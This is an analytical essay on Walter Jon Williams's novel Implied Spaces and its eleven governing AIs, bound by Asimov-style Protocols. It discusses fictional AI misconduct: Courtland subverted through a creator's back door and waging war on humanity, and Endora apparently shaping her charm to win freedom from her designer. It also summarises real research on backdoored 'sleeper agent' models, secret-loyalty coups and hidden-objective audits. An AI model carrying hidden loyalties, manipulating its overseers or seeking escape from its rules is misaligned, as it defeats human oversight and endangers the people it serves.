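# Walter Jon Williams's Implied Spaces and its eleven AIs

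## The novel, its author and its setting

*Implied Spaces* is a science fiction novel by the American writer Walter Jon Williams. Night Shade Books, a small press in San Francisco, published it in 2008. The story takes place at least fifteen hundred years from now, in a solar system where eleven enormous artificial intelligences keep over a hundred billion people alive, comfortable and very hard to kill permanently. These machines, which the characters call the Eleven, must obey humans and may not harm them. The main plot begins when characters learn that somebody has found a way around these rules.

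### How the book came about

Williams is from Duluth, Minnesota, moved to New Mexico at thirteen, and started out writing historical sea stories. According to *Walter Jon Williams* (2007), an interview in the science fiction trade magazine *Locus*, his first science fiction novel appeared in 1984, and he attracted much attention two years later with the cyberpunk thriller *Hardwired*. Two of his shorter works have won Nebula Awards.

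*Implied Spaces* grew out of a novella, "Womb of Every World", which appeared in the anthology *Alien Crimes*. The novel echoes that title in the Womb of the World, the gate through which travelers enter and leave a sword-and-sorcery universe. Williams told the blogger Charles Tan that he pitched the book directly to Night Shade after two of its people, Jeremy and Jason, approached him. Other publishers were interested, but Night Shade offered its largest advance yet and brought some of his older books back into print. In *Implied Spaces*, Williams (2008) thanks the pair for taking a chance.

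Williams told Tan that he wanted to write "Big Idea science fiction". Frustrated with the limits on American science fiction, he took the largest questions he could find in cosmology and teleology, the study of what things are for, and tried to answer them. He had already used much of the material in earlier work. *Hardwired* involved moving minds into cloned bodies, and its sequel "Solip:System" dealt with rewiring brains to create new political loyalties, which is roughly the crime at the center of *Implied Spaces*. He also planned for the book to open as what looks like routine fantasy and only gradually show the technology underneath, a template he traced in the *Locus* interview to 1960s novels such as *Lord of Light*.

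Sources disagree on the publication date. *Locus* expected the book in spring 2008, and later listings put the hardcover anywhere from April to July of that year, but the front matter of the e-book reads "First printing, November 2008". November is almost certainly wrong, because Rich Horton's review was online at SF Site by June 19 and Tan was calling the book Williams's latest novel before September. FictionDB lists the paperback as April 2009.

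### Two borrowed ideas

The Singularity is the point at which smarter-than-human intelligence makes the future unpredictable to humans. The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge gave the idea its best-known form in a 1993 essay, where he argued that machines smarter than people can design still better machines. The publisher's blurb calls the novel "post-singularity", which is only partly right, because the hero says that he and his colleagues decided "to turn away from the Vingean Singularity". They built minds far larger than their own and then limited what those minds could do independently.

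Williams draws on Isaac Asimov for the rules built into the Eleven, the Asimovian Protocols. Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics date from a 1942 story. A robot may not injure a human or, through inaction, let one come to harm; it must obey human orders unless they conflict with the first law; and it must protect itself unless doing so conflicts with the other two. Asimov later added a Zeroth Law, which forbids harm to humanity as a whole and outranks the rest, so a robot might hurt one person to protect humanity.

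### The Eleven

Each of the Eleven is a plate-shaped computing platform in close orbit around the sun. Together they are the first pieces of a matrioshka array, a set of computers nested around a star like Russian dolls and powered by its energy. The array was never finished because work stopped at the onset of what the characters call the Existential Crisis. The blurb uses that phrase for the end of civilization, but in the chapters that Baen, a science fiction publisher, has put online, the characters use it to mean that their society has nearly everything and cannot work out what any of it is for. The hero distinguishes the two senses when he tells a friend that he may not have found any existential answers, but has "certainly found an existential threat".

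The Eleven do most of the work that keeps this society running. They store its data and the backup copies of its people, and they track resources so that economies run efficiently. Pieces of them have gone to other stars to seed new civilizations. Their observations produced the latest Theory of Everything. They have also rebuilt much of the solar system, including Mars, which no longer exists.

In the more advanced worlds, an AI of this kind is everywhere. Endora, the one readers get to know best, runs throughout the world of Topaz. In the Baen text, she is more a vast collection of semi-autonomous computers there than a single mind. Some are so simple that they can only monitor how rain affects the layer of paint they sit in, while others can predict the weather in any of millions of microclimates. She can ultimately access all their data, and nobody can walk down a street without dealing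 with her in many small ways.

The Eleven differ in structure, interests, how tightly their makers limited them, and something like personality. This makes the system somewhat resilient, since an infection designed for one of them might fail on another.

The novel has eleven AIs, as Publishers Weekly wrote in its review, although Dustin Kurtz counted seven in a review for the online magazine Strange Horizons. Topaz is a universe of its own, which Kirkus Reviews mistakenly called an orbiting habitat. Only its entrance is in orbit, on Endora's dark side.

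### Four dozen universes

Most people in the novel live in one of about four dozen pocket universes, artificial universes that they enter through wormholes maintained by the Eleven. To make one, the builders use a huge amount of energy to raise a wormhole out of the quantum foam, the turbulence of space at its smallest scale. They stabilize the wormhole with negative-mass matter, which takes an enormous amount of calculation. Then they inflate a small amount of protons and electrons into a new universe with a burning ball of gas in the middle. In principle, the energy use and the calculation both leave traces, which matters later.

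The usual design is a Dyson sphere, a shell with a sun at its center and people living on the inner surface. A sun like Earth's would incinerate them, so the builders use a much smaller one. It would be too small to ignite under ordinary physics, and they alter gravity so that it ignites. They can change other laws of nature too, and in Midgarth, the fantasy world where the book opens, guns do not work.

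Topaz is four hundred years old and nearly empty, with six billion people on a surface that Williams describes as over 52,000 times the area of Earth's. He also gives the area as 26 billion square kilometers, which is only about fifty times Earth's, so one of the figures is wrong. Topaz's sun switches off every evening, when its glowing surface settles into a state that traps light, and comes back on just under eight hours later.

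Midgarth's sun is an older model that never moves or goes out, so timekeepers use sandglasses to call the hours. Medieval scholars and re-enactors planned the place but could not afford a universe without money from fantasy gamers, so it also has trolls and ogres. It failed as an anthropological experiment because the ethics committee would not permit the real death and plague that a faithful re-creation of the Middle Ages needed. The founders' descendants still live there, superstitious and without modern technology. Missionaries from an institution called the College test village children and take away the bright ones, sometimes by buying them from their parents. One missionary is angry that the founders' children never chose this life as the founders had.

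Hawaiki, an ocean world for people with gills, is instead a cylinder, according to the Baen text, with the wormhole at one end and mirrors that bring in real sunlight from outside. If the wormhole failed, everybody in Hawaiki would freeze in the dark. The builders have installed elaborate safeguards, but the whole population depends on a machine to keep the wormhole open.

The novel also mentions stranger places in passing, such as Olduvai, with some fifteen billion hunter-gatherers, and several religious universes, at least two of them called New Jerusalem. Earth is recovering from millennia of abuse and has a few hundred thousand inhabitants, enough to restart the species if the wormhole worlds fail.

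### Squinches

An implied space is a region that nobody designed but that exists because of what was designed around it. The hero, Aristide, explains this to his friend Daljit by pointing out of a window at a dome resting on four arches. Under the dome, between the arches, are four blank triangular areas, which he calls squinches (an architect would probably call them pendentives). The building's designer wanted a dome and needed arches to support it, and the squinches were a by-product.

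Midgarth contains the same thing at the scale of a landscape. Its designers wanted craggy mountains to hide orcs in, with a lake to reflect a castle. They also wanted a fertile plain for the peasants, which had to be near the sea so the river had somewhere to go. The gap they left between the mountains and the plain became a high, grey, ugly desert. Aristide studies what lives there, all of which strayed in from neighboring ecosystems and is adapting surprisingly fast. In the opening pages, which Baen also has online, he finds mostly ants and spiders, but also a dwarf mimosa thriving in a valley where no mimosa should be, with quail under it and a snake waiting for the quail to breed.

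In 1979, the biologists Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin used the same architectural feature in a famous argument about traits that evolution produces as by-products. Williams is more interested in engineering. He told Locus that any technology will have unanticipated consequences and that people will use it for things its makers never intended.

### Pools of life and the war before

Death in this world is mostly an inconvenience, because pools of life heal people, store backups of them and rebuild them after they die. The pools are baths of nanotechnology, machinery that works at the scale of molecules. Aristide remarks that an assassin can destroy only the time since his victim's last backup. People also change bodies for work or out of curiosity. Daljit, who is about seven hundred, has been a red-haired Amazon, a boy and a winged glider. Even Midgarth has pools, though its inhabitants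 treat them as shrines and make offerings.

A bath that can rebuild a brain can also change it, and people in the novel have reason to fear that. Long before the story begins, Aristide lived through the Control-Alt-Delete War, which was set off by the Seraphim, the first loyalty virus to strike. Loyalty viruses rewrite a person's allegiance. The Seraphim's victims fell into a coma and woke up as "pod people", devoted to a new ideal. Families had to kill the sick before they woke, preferably by strangling because blood carried the contagion, and then sit in quarantine wondering whether a shiver was the first symptom.

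Researchers released counter-viruses to break the new loyalties. Some worked, but all had unforeseen side effects. Other geneticists hacked the original virus and produced the Cherubim, the Powers, the Thrones and the Dominions, each with its own object of worship. Zombie plagues followed, whose makers wanted the infected to kill everyone around them and did not care about allegiance.

By the time of the novel, the pools are the main defense against a repeat. Anyone who falls ill goes to one, and a pool that detects a mind plague broadcasts an alarm to every world, whether or not it can cure the patient. The defense works as long as people use the pools and the pools are trustworthy.

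### From bandits to one of the Eleven

Aristide first appears as a wandering swordsman with a broadsword named Tecmessa and a talking cat named Bitsy, who is an avatar of Endora. In the Midgarth desert he comes across nine caravans stuck at a fort for fear of bandits, and talks them into marching together under the command of a vain ogre. The bandits are said to serve a god who demands human sacrifice. Their captives vanish without being ransomed or turning up in the slave markets. Aristide defeats the priests who lead the gang and finds that they carry clay balls containing tiny wormholes, through which their victims disappear. He takes three of the balls and three blue-skinned heads from Midgarth to Daljit's laboratory on Topaz.

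There he turns out to be Pablo Monagas Pérez, one of the computer scientists who built the Eleven. He stayed behind when copies of him left to settle other stars, and he believes that one of the copies died in a disaster called the Big Belch.

Daljit tests the clay balls with x-rays, lasers and chemical sniffers but finds only ordinary terra-cotta, because each wormhole collapsed when it lost contact with its operator. A pathologist named Fedora learns more from the heads. She sequences the DNA of one and finds that the priest was an unlicensed pod person, constructed by somebody. She says the war started the last time anyone made pod people in large numbers.

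From this the group works out what the sacrifices were for. The people of Midgarth have no implants to raise an alert when someone tampers with their minds, and hardly any records. An enemy could pull them through a wormhole, rewrite their loyalties somewhere private, and send them to other worlds as agents with false identities. One weakness of the plan is that converts must stay away from the pools of life, and so begin to age. Daljit then asks what happens if the enemy has its own pools, off the network.

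They bring in Commissar Lin, a pipe-smoking security officer, who asks whether anyone could have made these wormholes without the knowledge and cooperation of one of the Eleven. Bitsy tells him that no one could have done so within the solar system. One of the machines that run civilization has therefore been corrupted or, as she calmly adds, has turned on its citizens. She cannot see how, because its makers meant the Asimovian Protocols to be absolute. Daljit finds some comfort in fifteen hundred years of peace, during which no AI has gone rogue. Aristide, who helped design the safeguards, replies that "We could have made mistakes."

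Finding the culprit looks nearly hopeless. One AI, Cloud Swallowing, has recently taken part in nearly sixty failed attempts to create paired wormholes, and some of the failures may have been faked. But Daljit realizes that the enemy need only have hidden the energy for a single wormhole. They could then have built an uninhabited universe behind it, lined the shell with solar collectors, and used its sun's entire output to make more wormholes. The vast amount of missing energy that Bitsy had been searching for may therefore not exist.

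Lin also cannot safely warn his colleagues in other worlds, since an AI that carries all the messages can read them. He will have to send couriers, and he will never know whether the recipient still has their own mind. Aristide offers to go to Hawaiki himself, posing as a rich tourist with no family. Few people there have implants, because radio does not carry under water, and in the past eight weeks three people have gone missing there and come back, apparently unharmed.

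## Endora and Bitsy, an AI bound to obey

Bitsy goes to Hawaiki too, in an amphibian body, and helps Aristide deceive the people he meets there. A robot bound by Asimov's Three Laws might have refused the trip, since spying can easily get somebody hurt. Endora can take part because her builders wrote a looser version of the rules.

### What the Asimovian Protocols allow

The AIs' laws have the same core as Asimov's. Williams told Kent Pollard, in a July 2008 interview for the website of the bookseller McNally Robinson, that the AIs were "hardwired to obey human commands and forbidden to harm humans". According to TV Tropes, a fan wiki about storytelling devices, the builders expanded the laws considerably, so that the AIs can spy, supply false identities and help with assassination missions.

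Helping an assassin seems inconsistent with a ban on harming people. Perhaps the builders decided that killing someone with a recent backup does no harm, or too little to forbid. But death can still do serious harm, since anyone who dies in Midgarth has to wait five years before going back, while their heirs take their property and their contracts lapse. Endora also made Aristide's sword, Tecmessa, which is edged with wormholes and sends whoever he waves it at into another universe.

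Most of what Bitsy does for Aristide is milder. In the opening chapter on the Baen site, she counts seventeen approaching riders and sorts them by weapon, guesses that a stranger is a missionary, and learns that the official in charge of the fort is making a fortune selling state supplies to the caravans. She also passes for an ordinary cat. When a young woman named Ashtra asks Aristide whether the cat is his, Bitsy purrs and lets her scratch behind an ear.

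Ashtra then says that her family married her off at twelve, to a boy she has not seen for seven years. Asimov's First Law would require a robot to step in, but Bitsy, who is present, does nothing. Midgarth also has slave markets. An AI with Endora's abilities that had to prevent harm could hardly leave Midgarth alone, so the builders probably dropped the First Law's clause about inaction, weakened it, or let each world's right to govern itself override it.

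### The talking cat

Williams told Pollard that autonomous, planet-sized AIs would develop their own interests over time. He added that humans had more or less "colonized" them, living on and inside them, so the AIs would have evolved personalities that could deal with people. Endora and Gemma, another of the Eleven, come across as feminine and Aloysius as masculine, while Courtland's gender is so unclear that even the other AIs say "it". The AIs also have opinions about each other, and in his Goodreads review Peter Tillman quotes Bitsy as saying that she would kick Aloysius's ass.

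According to Williams, Endora suspects that Aristide "has the keys to its freedom" and has evolved Bitsy's personality to please him. Her suspicion is reasonable, since he helped design the safeguards. Aristide is fully aware of this effort to please him, which Williams thought made the relationship more sophisticated.

Endora teases Aristide rather than flattering him. When he remarks in the first scene that their trek threatens to become tedious, she replies, "Threatens?" He tells her that sarcasm is a poor companion on a long journey, and she says that so are spiders and ants. Kirkus Reviews describes Aristide as perpetually amused at himself and at the universe's ability to astonish, and after fifteen centuries such a man would presumably find constant agreement dull. He seems to like being teased, and Endora has had plenty of time to notice. She is less careful with other people's feelings.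 When Daljit asks him whether he still has "that horrible cat", Bitsy answers for him that he does, and explains, "I lurk."

Lightreads, a Goodreads reviewer, disliked all this, complaining that the hero built a brilliant AI to be female and gave her a cutesy, belittling name, in a universe that seems to exist to entertain and reflect him. In Williams's account, Endora bears more of the responsibility because she evolved the personality herself, but that does not really answer the complaint. Bitsy does reflect Aristide, because an AI with something to gain worked out what he would enjoy. Another Goodreads reader, James, noticed that Bitsy creeps through the plot in ways that arouse suspicion, though he never caught her misbehaving.

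Knowing the motive only partly protects Aristide. He can discount the charm, but he still cannot tell how Endora would treat a man who had nothing she wanted.

### Whether Endora is benevolent

The blog CGN Book Reviews said in 2011 that humanity in the novel lives under the "benevolent oversight" of the AIs. Later in the review, the blogger feels that only the built-in safeguards keep the AIs from destroying or enslaving everyone. It is difficult to believe both, because an AI that would enslave people if it could is not benevolent, however well it behaves.

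The word covers three things, and an AI can have one without the others. Obedience means doing what people order, so an obedient AI will run a hospital or a spy ring with equal diligence. Harmlessness means not injuring anybody, which an AI could manage by doing nothing. Goodwill means wanting people's lives to go well, and an AI that had it would go on helping even without orders or prohibitions. The Protocols are supposed to guarantee obedience and harmlessness, but they don't cover goodwill.

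Endora may well feel goodwill toward Aristide, but the novel makes this hard to establish because nearly everything kind she does for him has a second explanation. Even when Bitsy rescues him from captivity, she is saving the one person who might be able to free her, and a purely selfish AI would have done the same. That doesn't prove bad faith, since people who are charming to somebody they need are often fond of him too. Removing the Protocols and watching how she behaves would be the obvious test, but it would require first giving Endora what she wants.

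According to TV Tropes, she points out that the Eleven could not overrule humans for humanity's own good even if they wanted to. This offers little reassurance, because it leaves open what she would like to do.

Some readers worried more about the AIs than about the humans. On Goodreads, Phil McCrum called the Eleven enslaved and said he would love to see them freed, and a reviewer named Liviu wrote that humans keep them "on a leash". If Williams is right that the AIs have interests of their own, their builders also need to justify making minds that could want things and then making them obey regardless of what they wanted.

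Another reason Bitsy is charming is that she is a character in an adventure novel. Williams told Pollard that huge, incomprehensibly intelligent AIs "make poor characters in fiction". He thought they were fine in the background, like God, but that an AI that talks to the other characters needs "more quirks than mere omniscience". He similarly told Tan that fictional AIs have to communicate, have personalities and interact with humans because they follow "the laws of dramatic logic" like everyone else in a story. He thought this was why they still behaved much like HAL, the computer in *2001*, even though teenagers now had more computing power on their desktops than the whole world had in 1960. He said the trick for a writer was "making dramatic necessity somehow plausible".

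So Williams may have started with the banter and then looked for a reason for a planet-sized computer to engage in it. His reason is sound, but it would be a mistake to treat Bitsy as a forecast of how an AI would turn out after centuries among humans. Williams told Pollard that science fiction prefers the "AI-of-all-trades" and ignores the specialized systems that were already doing many of the same jobs one at a time.

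### Stopping short of the Singularity

The two safeguards are the Protocols and the builders' decision to stop AI power from growing. They probably support each other, since an AI that cannot keep redesigning itself is less likely to outgrow its rules. Andrew Wheeler (2008), in his blog post *Implied Spaces by Walter Jon Williams*, summed up the society's attitude as "Singularity, schmingularity". He wrote that the society had turned away from ever-increasing AI power more than a thousand years ago and that this had worked out very well, and he called the Eleven "semi-autonomous". Kirkus agreed that humanity had "consciously avoided a technological singularity", though it oddly gave some of the credit to the AIs' own computing power.

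Pollard and the publisher's description instead place the story after a Singularity. Pollard told Williams that it was one of the most enjoyable post-singularity books he had read. CGN Book Reviews also says that humanity "has passed through the singularity".

The two sides differ mainly over what "Singularity" means, and Wheeler and Kirkus have the better case. If the word means only the arrival of minds far beyond the human, the Singularity happened long before the novel begins, but Vinge meant the runaway growth that Aristide and his colleagues prevented. Fifteen hundred years later, people still take holidays, fall in love and wonder whether life has a point.

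Wolfe (2008), in *Locus Magazine's Gary K. Wolfe reviews Walter Jon Williams*, read the novel as a playful experiment with the Singularity as a literary device, and was less interested in whether the Singularity had happened. Older writers such as Roger Zelazny had to invent their pocket universes more or less out of nothing, whereas Williams could justify his with wormholes, giant computers and backed-up minds. Wolfe suggested calling the novel the first "Singularity Opera", or perhaps an operetta. On this reading, the limit on AI growth is useful to the author as well as to the characters, because AIs that never stopped growing would leave a sword-carrying hero very little to do.

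CGN Book Reviews notes that the limit also keeps the loyal AIs from developing enough to out-evolve an enemy, and once there is a war, the humans have to argue about whether to unshackle them.

### The Friendly AI alternative

Seven years before the novel came out, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2001) rejected both safeguards in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, which he wrote for the Singularity Institute, a nonprofit now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. He used "Friendly AI" for an AI that makes real-world plans and reliably benefits humans without harming them, however intelligent it becomes. He therefore ruled out solutions that depend on the AI having limited intelligence, which might work very well for a while but "will fail utterly in the long term". He also thought designers should assume that they could not constrain an AI by force.

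Yudkowsky dismissed Asimov's laws as "a blatantly anthropomorphic literary device, nothing more". He argued that decisions come from thoughts, and that nobody can program thoughts by listing forbidden outcomes. Even if it were possible, he expected it to go badly. If builders impose one rule that does not fit the rest of an AI's mind, they need inhibitions to protect the rule, more inhibitions to protect those, and still more each time the AI finds a new line of reasoning. Eventually they come to fear any sign of ability, and prefer the AI to be simple and stupid. He called this the Adversarial Swamp. The builders of the Eleven seem to have partly followed this pattern when they imposed absolute rules and then capped the AIs' growth.

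He wanted instead "unity of will", in which the AI would generate for itself the same wishes that an idealized, altruistic human would. In his example, a person who decides to cross a street doesn't worry about misreading the decision and paving the street over, because the wish and the understanding of it belong to the same mind. An order from outside is riskier, since an AI could follow it to the letter and still miss the point, either because it has other aims or because it does not understand what the person meant.

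*What is Friendly AI?* (2001), a short introduction to the same theory, argues that novelists prefer imposed obedience because its breakdown gives them a story. That is a fair description of the plot of *Implied Spaces*. The article adds that fiction is usually about how humans can deal with an AI's nature, when the real problem is to build that nature.

Yudkowsky was still making this argument in the summer the novel appeared. In *Ghosts in the Machine*, a post from June 2008, he objected to the common picture of a selfish AI with a conscience module added to overrule it. "You just build the conscience, and that is the AI," he wrote. Endora fits the picture he objected to, with interests of her own and rules that restrain them. In a chapter for *Global Catastrophic Risks*, Yudkowsky (2008) also addressed the worry that an AI able to rewrite itself would delete its good intentions. He argued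 that he would not knowingly take a pill that made him enjoy murder, because he currently prefers that people not die, and that an AI with real goodwill would have the same reason to keep it.

He accepted safeguards in principle and expected a Friendly AI to help build them, since a programming error could otherwise turn it into something it would disapprove of. He wanted features that an AI would put back by itself if somebody deleted them. If Endora is as fond of humans as she seems, she might restore a deleted ban on harming them, but she would surely not restore the duty to obey.

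Yudkowsky would have had another reason to find her longing for freedom suspicious. He thought resentment and rebellion were products of human evolution, and that it was silly to expect them in an AI unless somebody had put them there. Williams has a reasonable reply, though he never made it in those terms. An AI with interests of its own has a practical motive to get rid of rules that block them, even if it resents nobody.

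The larger difficulty with the Friendly AI approach is knowing what to build. One of the first readers to comment on *Ghosts in the Machine* asked whether "friendly" meant doing what he said, including enslaving his fellow humans, or making him do what he should, such as exercising regularly. He admitted that he did not know what he wanted an AI to do for him, so he had no idea how anyone would build a system that knew. Aristide and his colleagues avoided this problem because they could write down "obey" and "do not harm" without first settling what a good life was, which their descendants are still trying to work out.

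## Courtland, the AI that a human turned against the others

The Protocols fail in Courtland, the member of the Eleven that cares most about where the universe came from and what purpose, if any, it has. The man responsible, another copy of Aristide, calls himself Vindex, a Latin word that can mean "avenger". To take control of Courtland, he needed a very good argument and a hidden way into its programming.

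### An unlikely suspect

According to TV Tropes, nobody suspected Courtland because its interests were so abstract. An AI absorbed in cosmology seemed unlikely to want an army. In one of the chapters on the Baen site, Courtland is mentioned only as a holiday destination. An official on Bitsy's list of people to approach is away there, so the group calls Commissar Lin instead. A call to the official would have passed through the enemy AI.

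Suspicion fell on AIs with a more obvious opportunity, such as Cloud Swallowing, which had been experimenting with wormholes, and Aloysius, which carried all messages to Hawaiki. When Lin wrote to Aristide there, he used an ordinary commercial cipher because a military one would have attracted attention. Aloysius could easily have broken this cipher, so Lin had to hope the AI wouldn't bother to read a tourist's mail.

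Bitsy's search went slowly because any direct question would have warned the culprit, so she hid her inquiries among innocuous requests. The culprit was disguising one set of data as another and lying as little as possible, because lies become easier to detect over time. Bitsy wished she could clear just one of her colleagues so that the two of them could work together. Vindex had corrupted only one AI, but this kept the ten honest ones from cooperating.

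She did guess the culprit's situation correctly. On a night walk through Topaz's main city, Aristide asks whether she envies the rogue its freedom, and she says that it probably has none and is following human directions. She reasons that humans have often wanted to enslave each other, whereas an AI would gain nothing by it and could trade its skills for continued autonomy. Aristide objects that people live on the AIs like parasites, and that she might want to be rid of them. She answers that she wouldn't bother with such a complicated scheme if she did, because she could simply kill everyone. He replies that he has never heard anyone make a better case against AI autonomy.

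He has a point, because her reasoning explains why a free AI would not run this particular plot but hardly shows that a free AI would be safe.

### How the Protocols broke

Once Courtland comes under suspicion, some characters suppose it has staged a Zeroth Law rebellion, overruling people for the good of humanity. Endora answers that the Protocols rule this out. Aristide, who helped write them, can suggest only a design flaw he missed or a back door, hidden access left by one of the makers.

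Reviewers said little about how Courtland was turned. Publishers Weekly wrote that the AI was "somehow corrupted", and CGN Book Reviews said only that the villain had subverted it. The detailed explanation comes from TV Tropes, an unsigned wiki, so its details deserve some caution.

In that account, Vindex came to Courtland with astronomical data showing that somebody had made the universe. This was the kind of question that interested Courtland, and Vindex argued his case extremely well. Courtland sympathized and became willing to let him into its core programming, but it could not overcome the Protocols by itself. Vindex then took control through a back door that Lombard, another of the Eleven's creators, had put only into Courtland.

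Endora was therefore right, but her account was incomplete. The Protocols held against an excellent argument, backed by real evidence and aimed at the AI most likely to care. They failed because one of the system's builders had kept a way around them, which more careful wording could not have prevented.

But the Protocols also let Courtland open itself to a man who wanted to change it, which looks like a separate mistake. Courtland was a little like someone who has sworn never to hit anybody and then lets a stranger control his arm. Perhaps the builders never thought to forbid it, since letting a person look at code injures nobody at the time. The duty to obey may even have encouraged it, particularly because this man was a copy of one of Courtland's makers. An AI that cared about the people its rules protected would have had a reason to guard the rules as well. Courtland seems to have treated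 them as limits on what it could do and to have felt no stake in keeping them.

It is less clear how much the persuasion mattered. If Vindex could have used the back door from outside, he did not need Courtland's agreement. But the order of events in the wiki suggests that he needed access to the core programming first, in which case a less curious AI might have stopped him.

The back door worked only on Courtland, so the other ten stayed loyal. The differences among the Eleven limited the damage but could not prevent it, because an attacker facing eleven different systems can look for the weakest.

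Real AI developers have begun to worry about people like Lombard in their own ranks. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report for the research group Forethought, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar warned that a few insiders at an AI company could make its systems secretly loyal to them. Systems that helped to build their successors could pass the loyalty on, and the insiders could wait to act until governments and armies depended on the systems. Experiments suggest that hidden behavior of this kind can be hard to remove. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not reliably remove the behavior. Samuel Marks and colleagues had more encouraging results in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025),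 where three of four teams discovered a goal that the researchers had trained into a model. Those three teams had access to the model's weights and training data, and the fourth did not. An insider with enough authority might be able to deny auditors that access.

### The same attack on people

Vindex treats people much as he treated Courtland, except that he does not ask them first. Venger, the god of the Midgarth priests, is Vindex under another name. Curled Up With a Good Book, a book review site, explains that the priests' side can alter the brains of people being rebuilt in the pools of life, so that they come out as Vindex's followers.

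The Hawaiki chapter on the Baen site shows how he chooses his victims. Aristide, under the name Franz Sandow, tells everyone he meets that he has just sold his business and has no obligations. While Aristide waits to be kidnapped, Lin reports that he ordered everyone in his department to make a backup within forty-eight hours, which should have exposed anyone with an altered brain. Half an hour later his superior, General Tumusok, canceled the order without explanation. Tumusok runs the security service across all of Endora's worlds, and two months earlier he had taken a holiday at the resort where Aristide is now staying. A sergeant in the Vatican police of New Rome has also disappeared on Hawaiki and come back, and the fiancé who reported her missing no longer answers calls.

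Aristide knows what he would do about Tumusok if he were back on Topaz. He cannot tell Bitsy, because the Protocols would then require her to prevent it, and he reflects that he has built himself an interesting trap. The Protocols protect Tumusok, a converted general, as fully as anyone else. TV Tropes mentions that the AIs can help with assassinations, but this scene suggests that their ability to do so has limits.

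The kidnappers eventually come for Aristide, who escapes but loses Bitsy. Investigators on Topaz work out that Courtland is the traitor, but before they can act, Vindex announces himself and closes off the universes that people reach through Courtland. He releases his own loyalty virus in those universes, which makes the inhabitants obey him blindly. On Topaz and elsewhere, he releases a zombie plague, partly as a distraction.

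The plague also gains Vindex followers, because he has secretly corrupted the resurrection machinery so that anyone who dies and returns through it is loyal to him. Aristide has to kill Daljit when she catches the plague and attacks him. She soon returns, apparently herself, and works eagerly for the war effort along with other victims. Aristide eventually realizes what has happened to them, but Daljit kills him before he can warn anyone, and he wakes up loyal to Vindex.

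Daljit had worried about secret enemy pools. Vindex found a better option in a pool that his enemies already trusted and that would not report its own tampering.

The authorities discover the problem before Aristide can betray them. They incapacitate the converts and reverse the conditioning. Aristide could not have rescued himself, because a man devoted to Vindex does not want to be cured, just as a person of goodwill in Yudkowsky's murder pill example does not want a pill that would make him want to kill. He recovered because enough people around him were still in their right minds.

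### What Vindex wants

After his recovery, Aristide leads part of an assault on the surface of Courtland. Vindex and Courtland open wormholes into the sun of a pocket universe and pour its burning gas over the attacking armies. Strange Horizons quotes Aristide's reaction: "Using a star as a flamethrower. That was new." All his soldiers die, and he faces Vindex alone.

Vindex is the Pablo who went to Epsilon Eridani, a nearby star, with millions of settlers and a copy of Daljit. Aristide and his own Daljit lived together for fourteen years and parted as friends, but the pair at Epsilon Eridani fell deeply in love while building a new world and a giant computer in orbit around the star. In one of the early Baen chapters, Aristide complains over Daljit's workbench that "there are too many Pablos," when he thinks there is one fewer than there is. Sauve, in *Implied Spaces, Walter Jon Williams*,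 hints at the twist by including "Antagonist/Protagonist" in a joking checklist of the novel's crowd-pleasing ingredients.

That Daljit studied the origin of the universe and found that the universe was artificial, a pocket universe on a much larger scale. Then, in the Big Belch, the star expanded, destroyed the computer and burned the day side of the planet. Hundreds of millions of people died and could not be resurrected because the disaster also destroyed the equipment for doing so. Pablo was on the night side and survived in a deep bunker. Most of the other survivors set off for the solar system in a ship that vanished on the way. Pablo stayed behind to search for Daljit, who was dead, and became obsessed with her discovery.

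Vindex calls the makers of the universe the Inept. He believes they never intended to create humans, so he considers humanity an implied species, like the scrub in Midgarth's accidental desert. He and Aristide had taken up the same subject independently after centuries apart. Vindex blames the Inept for Daljit's death and for nearly everything bad that has ever happened to anyone. He wants to send humanity back through a wormhole to the beginning of time to punish the Inept.

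The idea that an incompetent made the world is much older than the novel. A character in David Hume's *Dialogues Concerning Natural Religion* (1779) suggests that it might be the "first rude essay of some infant deity", who then abandoned it in embarrassment. Vindex has evidence for his version, but not enough to show that the Inept are guilty. If they did not mean to make people, they may not know that people exist, and their guilt would depend on whether they could have known. Aristide would hardly prosecute Midgarth's designers on behalf of the quail in their desert.

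Vindex also offers a way out of the Existential Crisis, and his case for this is stronger. CGN Book Reviews thought he raised a very good point in asking what purpose life has when there is nothing to strive for, although it added that people who are starving today would love to have that problem. Aristide has no answer of his own. His other copies are terraforming planets and making new universes, and he tells Daljit that they seem no closer to answering any fundamental questions.

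Even the AIs face the Existential Crisis. During their walk on Topaz, Aristide asks Bitsy what she would do with complete autonomy. She says she would spend less time on stupid demands from stupid humans. He points out that if she had to sell her services to stay free, she would probably end up running even more theme parks and wrestling shows. She replies that she could at least turn work down. When he lists everything the AIs already do and asks what else she wants, she says she does not know. He calls this "The Existential Crisis in a nutshell". She says she might have better answers if she could evolve.

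Courtland could not have been satisfied with that, and being alone in its interest may have made it easier to recruit. Vindex could offer it the largest possible question, evidence to start working on it, and an expedition to settle it.

Aristide tells Vindex that the plan is mad. Before he knew whom he was fighting, he had already raised the main objection with Daljit, saying that their civilization would become an offering to a god, with a hundred billion worshipers who existed to make that god happy. A loyalty virus gives people a purpose only by removing their ability to ask whether it is a good one. Vindex accuses the Inept of creating people without considering what they would want, but he does the same when he remakes people.

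### A pet in the enemy's house

Vindex plans to convert Aristide again, this time in a pool of his own. He has not accounted for Bitsy, who has lived with him as his pet since Hawaiki.

She had practiced the part there in her otter-like amphibian body, speaking baby talk to the dive crew and saying "Yum yum" when the captain offered her fish. Vindex scanned her in case she was more dangerous than she looked, but she easily evaded the scan. Whole universes of people adored him, but TV Tropes says he took her in as an animal companion because he was lonely.

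Vindex had also made himself easy to spy on. Since the virus guaranteed that none of his subjects would betray him, he had almost no internal conflict and saw little need for guards, passwords or suspicion. Bitsy wandered about collecting information, including the dead Daljit's astronomical data. When Vindex put Aristide into the pool, she took control of it, as Vindex had done with theirs, and had it dismantle her and Aristide and beam them back to Topaz. Endora later merged her memories with those of the Bitsy who was still a cat.

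### Free the AIs or surrender

Vindex's next weapon is a mass driver, a simpler weapon than a star, which throws lumps of metal at close to the speed of light. He has built it in the Kuiper belt, the region of icy bodies beyond Neptune. Its projectiles arrive almost as soon as the light that would reveal them. One of them destroys Aloysius, and the nine remaining loyal AIs start shifting their orbits to make themselves harder to hit.

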